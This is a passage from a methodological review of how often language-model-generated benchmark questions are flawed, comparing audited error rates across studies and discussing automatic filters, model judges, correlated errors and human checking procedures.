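Some studies report much lower rates, mostly for questions that don't require the generator to combine documents. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models design benchmarks. Six models from 2025, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote nearly all of its 16,669 exam questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Each model received a card with topics, typical terms and sample questions, and otherwise relied on what it had learned in training. About 62% of the questions were multiple-choice with one correct option.

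Two raters checked a sample of 150 items, and both finished rating 146 of them. At least one rater found a fatal flaw in five of these, or 3.4%. Zheng and colleagues give no confidence interval for this rate, but Wilson's method, which suits small proportions, gives 1.5% to 7.8%. This interval assumes a simple random sample, but the sample was deliberately chosen to cover several quality levels, so the real uncertainty is somewhat different.

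The raters also rarely agreed on which items were bad. They disagreed on four of the 146, so both found a fatal flaw in only one item. Their overall agreement was 97.3%, but two people who almost never find a flaw will agree on most items by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was only 0.32. For ambiguity it was −0.88, so the raters disagreed systematically. The audit is therefore weak evidence of how many questions were ambiguous.

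*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests whether models correctly choose between using a software tool, asking for missing information and saying that they cannot help. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, generated the questions from human-written requests and tool descriptions. For one task, it rewrote a request to leave out a detail that the tool needed, and for the other, it wrote a related request that the tool could not fulfil.

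Ross and colleagues checked 50 questions of each kind. They found no flawed questions of the first kind and nine of the second, for an overall rate of 9%. Four of the nine referred to things that had not been mentioned, three could be partly answered without a tool, and two were too vague. They also found flaws in three of 150 generated answers (2%).

Ross and colleagues report overall question quality as 92% in one place and 82% in another, and answer quality as 94%. The 82% and 94% match the lowest category scores for questions and answers rather than the scores for the whole sample. Their detailed counts imply overall scores of 91% for questions and 98% for answers.

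These rates describe the generator after extensive tuning. After each change to the prompts, Ross and colleagues inspected about a tenth of the output, listed the errors and changed the prompts again. They also used this list for the final check, so they were looking mainly for errors they had already tried to prevent. XRAG's annotators, by contrast, judged each item against general criteria.

### When a database supplies the answer

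Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, built KGQAGen-10k from Wikidata, the public database that SynthKGQA also uses. Much as in SynthKGQA, a language model wrote each question, answer and database query, and a program checked the query's results against the answer. They then inspected 300 of the 10,787 items by hand and found 96% factually accurate, an error rate of 4% (confidence interval 2.3% to 6.9%).

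Cattaneo and colleagues cite a much higher failure rate of 10.38% for the same dataset, which is the share of questions that GPT-4o failed to answer correctly even with the supporting facts in the prompt. This rate does not measure how many questions are wrong, because GPT-4o can fail on a sound question or give the expected answer to a flawed one. Cattaneo and colleagues note that the causes of the failures are unclear.

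The researchers ran a similar test on their own dataset, and only 8 of 1,630 questions (0.49%) failed. Six had ambiguous wording, and the other two failed because of misspellings or strict answer matching. The two failure rates are not directly comparable, however, because each question in this test had two chances. If GPT-4o-mini failed on the reworded version, the researchers tried the original wording, and 47 questions passed on that second attempt.

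Factual accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a question is useful. Cattaneo and colleagues found that 9.4% of the test questions in KGQAGen-10k contain their own answer. A reader who checks only whether the answers are true will not catch this flaw.

Questions generated from a database can still have a high error rate. Zhang and colleagues also checked 60 items from Dynamic-KGQA, a dataset that other researchers generated with language models from a different knowledge graph, and found only 45% correct. One question asks which American actress is known for her work in a film in which she also acted. The reference answer is Lindsay Lohan, but nearly every American film actress would qualify.

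Human-written datasets did badly in the same audit. In WebQSP, whose answers came from crowd workers, only 52% of the sampled items were correct, and the average for all the datasets was 57%. Many of the failures were outdated answers, such as one that still names a former president of Peru. A developer who rejects generated questions because half are wrong has reason to check the human-written alternative too.

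### Ill-formed questions about technical manuals

In *DKL*, Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026) studied how to teach a model the contents of new documents. For their test, they reused generated question-answer pairs about two IBM technical manuals. The pairs came from *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation* (2025), which describes generating questions from sections of single chapters.

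Three domain experts rated a model's responses to 50 questions about each of two manuals. They could also mark a question or its reference answer as ill-formed, meaning vague, incomplete or dependent on missing context. A question such as "What does the second command do?" would be ill-formed because it makes sense only to someone with the chapter open. A majority of the experts marked 9 question-answer pairs from the first manual and 15 from the second as ill-formed, or 24% overall.

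The 24% rate is high for questions that each need only one document, and the true share of bad items may be higher. The experts saw the question, the reference answer and the model's response, but not the source passage. Unless they knew the subject well enough, they could not tell when the manual contradicted a clear, confident answer. The 24% mostly reflects bad wording, whereas the FRAMES figure measures hallucination, so the two rates may count largely different errors.

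### Counts from 2026

Newer generators may make far fewer mistakes, but the available counts from 2026 are hard to compare with XRAG's. *VAKRA* (2026) presents a benchmark for models that answer questions by chaining calls to software tools and document searches. Three annotators scored 60 generated questions from each of two groups. They rated 87% of the questions that needed several steps as high quality, and 96% of those that also needed several kinds of source.

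The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, since each had only 60 questions, and it would be surprising if adding sources made questions better. If eight of the 60 multi-step questions were bad, the confidence interval for their error rate would run from about 7% to 24%. The samples came from the benchmark's sets of 869 and 644 questions, so the error rates may not apply to everything the generator wrote.

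In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), Qwen3-Max, a recent model, drafted questions about treatment guidelines, and an internist with more than ten years of experience reviewed them. The internist approved 20 of 32 in the first round. The final set has 160 questions, of which 40 (25%) carry a correction. A correction might fix a dangerous clinical mistake or merely improve the wording, so 25% is an upper limit on serious errors among the approved questions.

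*RARE* comes closer to multi-document questions. GPT-5 wrote questions that combine up to four facts, which may come from different passages, and a smaller model filtered the questions. When researchers checked 240 of them, they found 12 bad questions among the 120 that the filter had passed and 61 among the 120 that it had rejected.

The residual error rate was thus about 10%, but the raw rate depends on how much the filter rejects. If *r* is the rejected share,

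raw error rate = *r* × 61/120 + (1 − *r*) × 12/120.

The result is 18% if the filter rejects a fifth of the questions, 30% if it rejects half and 43% if it rejects four fifths. Combining the two samples gives 73 bad questions out of 240, or 30%, which is the right estimate only if the filter rejects half. Researchers who publish an audit of a filter should also give its rejection rate so readers can do this calculation.

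Error rates are much lower for questions about single facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) checked a fact and its ten questions by hand whenever four leading models all failed at least one of the questions. Of the 237 facts checked, 43 had low-quality questions, which is less than 2% of the whole dataset. The true rate is probably higher because the check missed errors where at least one model gave the expected answer. A further sample of 50 facts where three of the four models were wrong contained three more errors.

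None of these results replaces XRAG's count. A replacement would require people to read a current generator's questions before any filtering, and each question would have to depend on at least two documents.

### The rates side by side

The table gives the main figures. "Usable as written" excludes items whose answers the annotators had to correct.

| Study | Generator | Source documents per item | Who judged | Items judged | Earlier filtering | Rate |
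|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Several | The researchers | Not reported | None reported | Over 30% hallucinated |
| Liu and colleagues, English pairs | GPT-4o | 2 | Professional annotators | 2,950 | None | About 56% not usable as written |
| Liu and colleagues, mixed-language pairs | GPT-4o | 2 | Professional annotators | About 1,000 per language | None | 33% (Spanish) to 69% (Chinese) not usable as written |
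| Bhushan and colleagues | A language model in an earlier study | 1 | Three domain experts | 100 | Unclear | 24% ill-formed |
| Ross and colleagues | Mixtral 8x22B | 0 (tool descriptions) | The researchers | 100 questions | Repeated prompt tuning | 9% flawed |
| Zheng and colleagues | Mainly six models from 2025 | 0 (topic cards) | Two raters | 146 | Mixed quality levels | 3.4% fatally flawed |
| Zhang and colleagues, KGQAGen-10k | A language model with database access | 0 (database facts) | The researchers | 300 | Database query | 4% factually wrong |
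| KGQAGen-10k, as cited by Cattaneo and colleagues | The same | 0 (database facts) | GPT-4o | Questions in the dataset | Database query | 10.38% answered wrongly |
| *RARE* | GPT-5 | Up to 4 facts | NLP researchers | 120 | Model-based filter | 10% bad |
| *VAKRA* | A language model | Several steps or sources | Three annotators | 60 per group | Sample from the benchmark | 13% and 4% below the quality threshold |
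| *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* | Qwen3-Max | Clinical guidelines | One internist | 160 | Approved questions only | 25% corrected |

Averaging the last column would be meaningless because the studies counted different things. Even for XRAG alone, Liu and colleagues could have reported any of five figures as the error rate for the same 2,950 items: about 10% had unnatural questions, 28% had unanswerable ones, 46% lacked a correct answer even after correction, 49% failed at least one check, and 56% were not usable as written.

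The measured error rate also depends on how strict the judges are. Zheng and colleagues asked judges to look for fatal flaws, so a slightly ambiguous question could pass. XRAG's annotators rejected questions that were correct but sounded unnatural. The two teams would probably have reported considerably different error rates for the same items.

The yield, or share of drafts kept, causes even more confusion because developers also discard good questions. *DR Pixel* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific papers, kept fewer than 25% of its drafts. Most of the losses came from one filter, which cut the surviving share from 85% to 27%. It removed questions that a curious reader of the paper's abstract would be unlikely to ask. Many of those questions may have been accurate and answerable but less natural than the developers wanted.

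### Better generators, easier tasks or earlier filtering

The highest error rates in the table come from 2024 models, and most newer ones have lower rates. Some of the difference must come from better models, but these studies cannot show how much.

Mixtral 8x22B was generally weaker than GPT-4o, yet its error rate was 9%, compared with GPT-4o's 56% in XRAG. The obvious explanation is that their tasks differed. Mixtral had to change a request or write a new one about a single tool, while GPT-4o had to find a connection between two news stories. Mixtral's results also varied with the task. None of 50 questions were flawed when it only had to remove a detail, but nine of 50 were flawed when it had to invent a request.

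*BenchBench* allows a fairer comparison of generators because all six main models wrote items to the same specifications. Automatic checks discarded 3.5% of GPT-5 mini's items and 14.1% of those by Qwen3-Next, an open model. These checks also covered formatting and other requirements, so a rejected item did not necessarily have a wrong answer.

The human audit is too small to confirm the ranking. Raters found no fatal flaws in 25 items by GPT-5 mini and two in 25 by Qwen3-Next, but GPT-5 mini's true rate could still be as high as about 13%. Distinguishing a 3% error rate from a 10% one would normally require about 190 items from each model.

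The share of a generator's questions that are discarded also depends on the language. The checks discarded 6.4% of the English computer-science questions by Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 2025 open model, but 23.9% of its Chinese ones. For Qwen3-Next, from the Chinese company Alibaba, they discarded 8.1% in English and 5.0% in Chinese. A developer who chose between the two by their English results would pick Llama 4 Maverick, the worse model for writing a Chinese benchmark.

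Filtering can lower the error rate even if the generator doesn't improve. Cattaneo and colleagues reached their 0.49% failure rate only after discarding at least three quarters of the candidate questions. Do and colleagues also measured IRB's 5.5% error rate after automatic checks, and their small generator, GPT-4.1-mini, worked from Wikipedia's footnotes.

For a developer with real documents and no database, XRAG is still the most relevant precedent, although its 56% error rate is probably too high for a current model. A small pilot would give a better estimate. The developer could run the old and new generators on the same article pairs, remove the model names, mix the items, and have the same annotators judge all of them before any filtering. About 150 items from each generator would normally be enough to detect a fall in the error rate from 56% to 40%, and about 45 from each would be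 enough if the rate has halved to 28%.

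## Filtering out bad questions automatically

An automatic filter drops or flags questions before anyone reads them. Some filters are ordinary programs, and others ask a language model to answer or assess each question. It makes sense to start with the filters that use the least compute. Comparing two pieces of text takes almost none, while having several models answer every question can take as much as generating the questions.

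### Matching quotations to the source

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool that writes test questions from a user's documents. The generator has to quote the passages that support each answer. A program then finds the closest match to each quotation in the source text and scores their similarity, with 1 for an exact match. The tool keeps a question if its quotations score above 0.85 on average.

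This check catches invented quotations. If the answer is "Kalvik, in a house fire" and the generator quotes a sentence about a fire, the program won't find that sentence on the museum's page. But the program doesn't check whether a real quotation supports the answer. The wrong answer "Torsund" passes if the generator quotes the real sentence about Jonas Lind's death, and XRAG's question about Walmart and ALDI would pass because both of its quotations are real.

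The threshold also allows small changes. A 100-character quotation can pass with 14 wrong characters, and changing $1,000,000 to $7,000,000 takes only one. Averaging the scores lets even less accurate quotations pass, since two exact quotations can make up for a third that scores 0.6. A developer can fix both problems by requiring every quotation to pass on its own and every number in it to match exactly.

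Trained annotators, three per question, rated 2,000 of the questions that survived filtering and found about 85% valid. The rate was 96% for questions written by OpenAI's o3-mini and 81% for those written by Qwen2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba. However, o3-mini's questions were the least varied, perhaps because it kept to simple facts.

The 85% is the share of questions that annotators judged clear, sensible and answerable from the text. The annotators saw the generator's answer, but its correctness was not one of the criteria. The share of sound items can be much lower, since many of XRAG's answerable questions had wrong answers. Shashidhar and colleagues give no validity rate for unfiltered questions, so it is unclear how much the quotation check helped.

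### Retrieving the source from the question

Round-trip consistency checks whether a generated question leads back to the answer or passage it came from. In *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (2019), a model answered each generated question from its passage, and the researchers kept the question only if the answer matched the original one. *Promptagator* (2022) adapted the idea to search, keeping a question only if a search system returned its source passage among the top results. Both projects were making training data, and both got better models from the filtered questions.

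The search version catches vague questions. "What does the second command do?" fits many pages of a technical manual, so the right page is unlikely to come up first. The search version doesn't check the reference answer, so a clear question with a wrong answer passes.

This filter works badly on multi-document questions. The Osterby question mentions the footbridge but not Marta Lind, so a search should find the local history page but may well miss the museum's page. A filter that required both pages would discard the question because it leaves out Lind's name, even though that omission is what makes it a multi-document question.

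Test results in *RARE* suggest how many questions such a rule could remove. Among questions that combine four facts, a strong search system had all the necessary passages in its top ten results for 66.4% of the Wikipedia questions, 27.9% of the patent questions and 5.0% of the questions about US law. Used as a filter, this system would have removed between about a third and 95% of the questions, depending on the source, and kept the ones it already handled well.

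Duplicated information causes more false alarms. In the same study's collection of financial reports, 63% of the facts also appear in another passage, so a search may return an equally good passage instead of the original. The filter should accept any passage that states the fact. For a multi-document question, requiring the search to find only one of the source documents is also safer.

### Answering with documents missing

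A multi-document question should be impossible to answer without the documents, or with any one of them missing. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long reports, laws and manuals, tests for both conditions. Its pipeline first gives a language model the question alone, and rejects the question if general knowledge or the wording gives away the answer. This check rejected more of the 3,550 candidate questions than any other filter.

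The second check leaves out one chapter or section at a time. If the generator built the question from a set of sections *U*, the requirement is:

for every section *u* in *U*, the question is not answerable from *U* without *u*.

With two documents, this means trying each document alone. It would catch the version of the Osterby question that names Marta Lind.

The check let many single-page questions through. When experts later marked the evidence for the 1,519 questions in the final benchmark, 416 (27%) needed only one page. This may be partly because the pipeline rewrites questions after the check, and the new wording can make one of the sections unnecessary. A developer should therefore run the check on the final wording. The generator's lists of evidence pages were also unreliable, averaging nine pages per question, while the experts' lists averaged 2.3.

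A good question can look bad if a model guesses the answer. If a question asks whether Adele or Ed Sheeran started performing earlier, a model without documents has an even chance of being right. Filtering on a single attempt would discard about half of the good questions of this type. Allowing "I don't know" as an answer, as Liu and colleagues did when they tested models without articles, should reduce guessing.

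A filter that discards items when the model's answer matches the key can also favour wrong keys. Suppose a model correctly remembers from its training data that Marta Lind died in Kalvik. The filter discards the item if the key is "Kalvik", but keeps it if the key is wrongly given as "Torsund".

### Having several models answer

One automatic filter checks whether a model that has all the documents can reach the reference answer. In the simplest version, the model that wrote the question also answers it. *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023) had GPT-4 answer its own questions a second time and discarded every item whose two answers differed. This also removes good questions, as *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) notes of an earlier filter of the same kind. That paper made up for the losses by generating two questions for each answer.

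Using several other models gives more information. If they disagree, the question may be ambiguous. If they agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, the key may be wrong. If most of them decline to answer, the documents may not contain enough information to answer the question. The filter fails when all the models make the same mistake, and it discards hard questions that only the best models can answer.

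The clearest measurement of how much data is discarded by requiring models to agree comes from a related task, detecting hallucinations in chatbot answers. To build the *MUCH* dataset for this task, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each label every claim in 6,448 answers as correct or incorrect, using extracts from Wikipedia. They kept an answer only if the two models agreed on all of its claims, which left 4,873 answers, or 75.6%.

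Two people labelled random samples taken before and after this step. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha), rose from 0.797 to 0.922, so the filter evidently removed many cases that people also found ambiguous.

The filter removed long answers far more often than short ones, because one disagreement was enough to discard an answer. Based on the published totals, the discarded answers averaged about 8.5 claims and the remaining ones 4.3. A benchmark developer who required agreement on every fact behind a question would be most likely to discard the questions with the most facts.

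Even after filtering, the two people agreed with each other more than with the models. The labels both models gave matched those of the two people with kappas of 0.82 and 0.85. So a person's check is still needed even when models agree. In *AgentHop*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had three models automatically check their questions about linked scientific papers, and still had seven people audit the questions that passed.

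### Asking a model to judge

A judge is a language model that evaluates an item against a list of criteria. It is the most flexible filter because the criteria can cover anything from the clarity of the question to the correctness of the answer.

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo imitate two human-written reading tests. DROP questions require calculations with the numbers in a passage, and CondaQA questions test what follows from a negated statement. The model wrote eight questions per passage, and the researchers kept the first that passed a series of checks, each a separate request to a model. For DROP, the checks rejected questions that needed only one part of the passage, combined several questions or required outside knowledge. The share of valid questions rose from 25% to 88.7% for DROP and from 37.5% to 72.8%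 for CondaQA.

Writing eight questions per passage gives the filter more to choose from. If each draft had an independent 25% chance of being valid, about 90% of passages (1 − 0.75⁸) would have at least one valid question, though the judge would still have to identify it.

These gains can't be credited to the filters alone, because the researchers also kept improving the prompts. One of them read 16 new questions for each promising version. The starting rates also come from samples of 16, so the true value behind the 25% could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. Even a perfect score in a small pilot is weak evidence, since the last DROP prompt scored 16 out of 16 and then 88.7% on about 100 questions.

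One of the paper's authors judged a question "valid" if it followed the instructions for the original test. Other researchers in the field rated a smaller set more strictly, accepting 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions, compared with the author's 77.4%. The prompts also didn't transfer well. Asking for one question of each reasoning type helped with DROP but made the CondaQA questions much worse.

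*C-FAITH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a judge to check answers as well. For its Chinese test of hallucination, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B wrote questions, correct answers, deliberately wrong answers and a label for the type of error in each wrong answer. The same model then checked all four parts against written rules and discarded uncertain cases. Human annotators read 300 examples of each part from the unchecked data and 300 from the checked data.

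| Part of the item | Accurate without the check | Accurate with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| Deliberately wrong answer | 92.0% | 99.0% |
| Label for the type of error | 76.0% | 94.3% |

The check clearly improved the wrong answers and the labels. For the correct answers, which matter most in an ordinary benchmark, the annotators found 11 errors in one sample and four in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. These questions were also easier to check than XRAG's, because the generator took the knowledge for each one from a single document.

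The team also used the judge's feedback to rewrite the generator's prompts, and the share of items that passed every check rose from 62.5% to 88.4%. The judge determines which items pass, so this share would also rise if the new prompts led the generator to make errors that the judge does not detect.

*RARE* has the best data on questions that combine several facts. Its judge, GPT-5 Nano, rejected any question that failed even one criterion, and about half of the rejections that humans audited were mistakes.

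If the judge rejects half of all questions, the published figures suggest that it catches 84% of the bad ones and rejects 35% of the good ones. Like the raw error rate, these shares depend on how much the judge rejects. If it rejects a fifth of all questions, the same audit implies that it catches 56% of the bad ones and rejects 12% of the good ones. If it rejects four fifths, it catches 95% of the bad ones and rejects 69% of the good ones.

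Current models can still be poor judges. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, with one sentence meant to be acceptable and the other unacceptable. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs, and for 19 pairs no more than half of them had chosen the sentence meant to be acceptable. When the models had to make the same choice, they caught only 9% to 20% of these doubtful pairs, while a single person caught 47%.

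The models still agreed with most people on about 94% to 95% of all pairs, because most of the benchmark's labels were right. High overall agreement with people is therefore poor evidence that a judge catches bad items. The English result depends on only 19 pairs. The gap was smaller for Quebec French, where the models caught 38% to 46% of the 112 doubtful pairs and one person caught 50%. Judging grammar also differs from checking a question against documents, where the judge can look up the evidence.

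### Recalculating the answer in code

A program can check some answers without relying on a model's judgement. In *InfoSynth*, Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write Python problems with solutions and tests. Software ran each solution and returned the results to the model, which could correct its work. The researchers discarded problems that still failed, which removed 16% to 57% of each of their six datasets. They then read 100 problems from each dataset and found 96% to 98% fully correct.

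Passing the tests shows only that the solution and the tests are consistent. The same model wrote both, so both can contain the same mistake about what the problem requires. Running the code also doesn't detect unclear wording. Some problems didn't specify what to do with an empty list, for example, so the pipeline needed an extra step to add such details.

*X-Coder* (2026) shows how many errors can remain after automatic filtering. Its coding tasks, which were for training, had been through voting and execution checks, but an audit of 150 found that 12.7% of the reference solutions were wrong. The same share of tasks had wrong expected test outputs, and in 94% of those errors the expected output was empty. The researchers added a simple rule to reject such tests. Reading a sample of the tasks that pass the filters can therefore reveal a fault that a program can catch.

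For questions about documents, code can check sums, dates and comparisons. More than half of XRAG's English items are aggregation or comparison questions, though some have no numbers to check. In the Walmart item, a program could flag "exceeded" but not "donated".

*SynthDocBench* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about long documents that contain charts. Recalculating the numerical answers removed fewer than 2% of the chart-reading questions. Two of the researchers read 100 questions from the benchmark and rejected four because the wording did not make clear what the question referred to.

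### How many bad items remain

A developer can estimate the residual error rate from three numbers: the raw error rate *b*, the share of bad items that the filter catches *c*, and the share of good items that it loses *g*. Out of all generated items, *b*(1 − *c*) are bad and survive, and (1 − *b*)(1 − *g*) are good and survive. Therefore

residual error rate = *b*(1 − *c*) / [*b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *g*)].

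If 30 of 100 items are bad, a filter that catches 80% of them leaves six. If it also wrongly removes 10% of the 70 good items, 63 remain, so 6 of the 69 surviving items, or 8.7%, are bad. The table shows how this percentage changes with the initial share of bad items and the shares of bad and good items that the filter removes.

| Raw error rate | Bad items caught | Good items lost | Yield | Residual error rate |
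|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 10% | 69% | 8.7% |
| 30% | 80% | 40% | 48% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 95% | 10% | 65% | 2.3% |
| 56% | 80% | 10% | 51% | 22.0% |
| 10% | 40% | 10% | 87% | 6.9% |

Losing good items wastes money and also raises the error rate. In the second row, the filter leaves the same six bad items, but they make up a larger share of what remains. A filter reduces the error rate only if it removes a larger share of the bad items than of the good ones.

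The fourth row uses XRAG's raw error rate. Even if a filter caught four fifths of the errors, more than one in five of the remaining items would be bad, so a generator with this error rate needs either a much better filter or people to read every item that passes. To get from a 30% raw error rate to 1% while losing 10% of the good items, a filter would have to catch about 98% of the bad ones.

The last row is for a better generator, whose errors may be harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 models as generators and as verifiers of each other's answers. Weak generators often gave self-contradictory answers, which made their errors easy to reject. Stronger generators made fewer of these mistakes, and their remaining errors were harder for the verifiers to detect. If the raw error rate falls from 30% to 10% but the filter catches only 40% of errors instead of 80%, the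 residual rate improves only from 8.7% to 6.9%.

Real pipelines can do better than this. In *DocSkill*, two annotators reviewed each of 1,200 question-answer pairs that the pipeline had kept, and a third settled disagreements. They checked that the question was answerable, the answer was correct, the evidence was sufficient, and the question really required more than one page. Of the 1,200 pairs, 4.7% failed at least one test. The sample size puts the true rate between about 3.6% and 6.0%.

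Strict checks can also leave very few items. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark made by transforming existing questions, started with 1,964 candidates, and only 15% passed the automatic checks on the first attempt. After revision and human validation, the benchmark had 287 questions. Losing this many candidates is affordable when generation costs a few cents per question, but the remaining questions may not cover the same subjects as the original candidates.

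### Filters that share the generator's mistakes

Adding a second filter helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the earlier example with 30% bad items, suppose each filter catches 80% of the bad items and loses 10% of the good ones. If the filters are independent, the second reduces the residual error rate from 8.7% to 2.1%. If it misses exactly the same bad items as the first but loses 10% of the remaining good ones, it raises the rate from 8.7% to 9.6%.

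Models from one family are likely to share mistakes because they are trained on much of the same data and often have similar designs. If GPT-4o changes "pledged" to "donated", another OpenAI model may well miss the error.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested the most extreme case, a model that checks its own answers. Six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of the others, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times higher after adjusting for how lenient each model was in general. A model that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 37% and 68% of its own.

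Choosing a model from a different developer helps only partly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, because when the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing a mistake.

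*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. When an unlikely event happens, all reasonable forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they share no flaw.

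It is therefore sensible to combine a judge from a different developer than the generator's with checks that don't depend on a model, such as matching quotations and recalculating sums. For convenience, benchmark creators often use a judge from the same developer instead. *RARE* used a generator and a judge from the same company, and *C-FAITH* used the same model for both.

### Keeping only the questions that models fail

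Filters based on models' answers or judgements tend to make a test easier. Tang and Qu looked at sentence pairs whose labels most people supported. Ten open models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on the pairs that the main filter flagged than on the pairs it accepted. Removing everything the filter flagged raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points but hardly changed their ranking. Removing the same number of random pairs left the average unchanged. Gill and colleagues also found that most models scored higher on the team's generated questions than on human-written ones.

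One way to filter questions automatically is to keep only those that models get wrong. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, discarded every multiple-choice question that both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 answered correctly, in order to remove questions that a model could answer from memory. The researchers then checked the remaining questions by hand for hallucinations. This manual check is essential because models are also marked wrong on questions whose answer key is wrong, so the filter can keep those questions too.

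Suppose that 5% of 1,000 items are bad, and that a model answers 80% of the sound items correctly but fails 95% of the bad ones. It fails 190 of the 950 sound items and about 47.5 of the 50 bad ones. If the developer keeps only the failures,

47.5 / (190 + 47.5) = 20%

of the kept items are bad, four times the original share. The problem gets worse as models improve. With a model that answers 95% of the sound items correctly, half of the kept items are bad.

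HeurekaBench's rule is less strict because it keeps a question if either model fails it. With the same illustrative numbers and two models that fail independently, about 13% of the kept questions would be bad. If the two models always failed the same questions, the share would again be 20%.

It is safer to remove errors before selecting for difficulty. In *XL-DocBench*, experts verified 2,104 of the candidates before the researchers removed 585 as too easy. But if 1% of the verified items were still bad, keeping only those that the model with 80% accuracy fails would raise that share to 4.6%, so the developer should audit the final selection again.

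## Checking and correcting questions by hand

People have to read the questions that pass the automatic filters, and their time is usually the largest cost of building the test. The fastest way to check a reference answer is to read it and then search the documents for support, but a person who has already seen a plausible answer is less likely to notice that it is wrong. To address this, developers can have one person check the item with the answer in view and another answer the question without seeing it.

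### The order of the judgements

Liu and colleagues gave XRAG's checkers the question, the generator's answer, both full articles and a set of worked examples. The checkers made four judgements in a fixed order:

1. Is the question clear and natural? Checkers went by gut feeling and took no more than ten seconds.
2. Do the two articles answer it? Checkers searched the articles for the names in the question. They could look up background in an encyclopaedia, but the answer had to be in the articles.
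3. Is the generator's answer correct? If not, they wrote the correct one.
4. What does each article contribute? They marked it as sufficient on its own, as containing some of the necessary information, or as irrelevant.

Checkers stopped as soon as they found a question unnatural or unanswerable. This saved a lot of time, because they could make the ten-second judgement without reading two XRAG articles, which together have at least 1,800 words. The time limit probably also excluded some good questions, since a question that links several facts can take longer than ten seconds to understand.

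Judging what each article contributes tests whether the item is really a multi-document question. Liu and colleagues do not report how many items failed this test. It should be judged separately because a generator can write a good question and still list the wrong evidence. In *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2025), people agreed with a model's verdicts on 97% of 200 sampled questions but with only 92% of its evidence-page labels.

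XRAG's guidelines don't require checkers to consider whether a question has other defensible answers. A checker who finds two figures that add up to $11 million has no reason to ask whether the companies donated the money or only pledged it. Developers could add a judgement after the third: "Could a careful reader of these documents give a different answer?"

### When to edit and when to discard

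XRAG's checkers could correct an answer but not a question. Annotators for *ChineseSimpleVQA* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) could edit much more. In this benchmark, a model must identify what a picture shows and then give a fact about it. Annotators could rewrite the question or the answer, replace an unsuitable picture with one from the web, and check facts with a search engine. They discarded only the items they could not improve.

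Gu and colleagues then compared the annotators' versions with a model's check and kept only the items on which the two fully agreed. This removes some human mistakes, but also items where the person was right and the model was wrong.

Editing makes sense when the documents make the repair obvious and the edited question still asks for the same thing. A checker can add a date, write out a full name, correct a sum or change "donated" to "pledged" in a minute or two. If the repair needs a new connection between the documents, the checker is writing a new question and may as well discard the old one. Edits can introduce errors, so another person should check the edited item from the beginning.

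Checkers also need practice before they start. *ProMQA-Assembly* (2025) presents 646 questions about assembling objects, 599 of them written by language models. Each annotator read the guidelines and got feedback on ten practice items before doing the rest. Someone who had helped develop the guidelines settled disagreements, and nobody checked their own questions. Kell, Roberts and colleagues (2024) ran a pilot for *RealMedQA*, a set of clinical questions, to find out why checkers disagreed, and revised the instructions. They also hid whether a medical student or GPT-3.5 had written each question, so that checkers could not judge the model's questions more strictly.

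### Answering without the reference answer

The best evidence that a visible answer influences people comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a pre-registered experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. People who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them, and their labels moved towards the model's. They felt more confident but worked no faster. The tasks were subjective, so the effect may be weaker for questions with one definite answer. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes the simple precaution of revealing the model's output only after annotators have recorded their own judgement.

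For *SATA-BENCH* (2025), checkers reviewed 1,650 questions that can have several correct options, seeing the reference answer next to four anonymous answers from different models. At least two people, each earning at least $35 an hour, judged every question, and a third settled disagreements. The other answers give checkers a reason to question the reference answer, but checkers may simply side with the majority, which can be wrong because different models often make the same mistake.

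A second person who sees only the question and the documents avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues used this method to test their cleaned set. They drew 200 of the roughly 1,500 English items that had passed the first check and gave them to a separate group of annotators, who had to read both articles carefully and answer no more than one question an hour. XRAG's three judge models then compared the annotators' answers with the reference answers.

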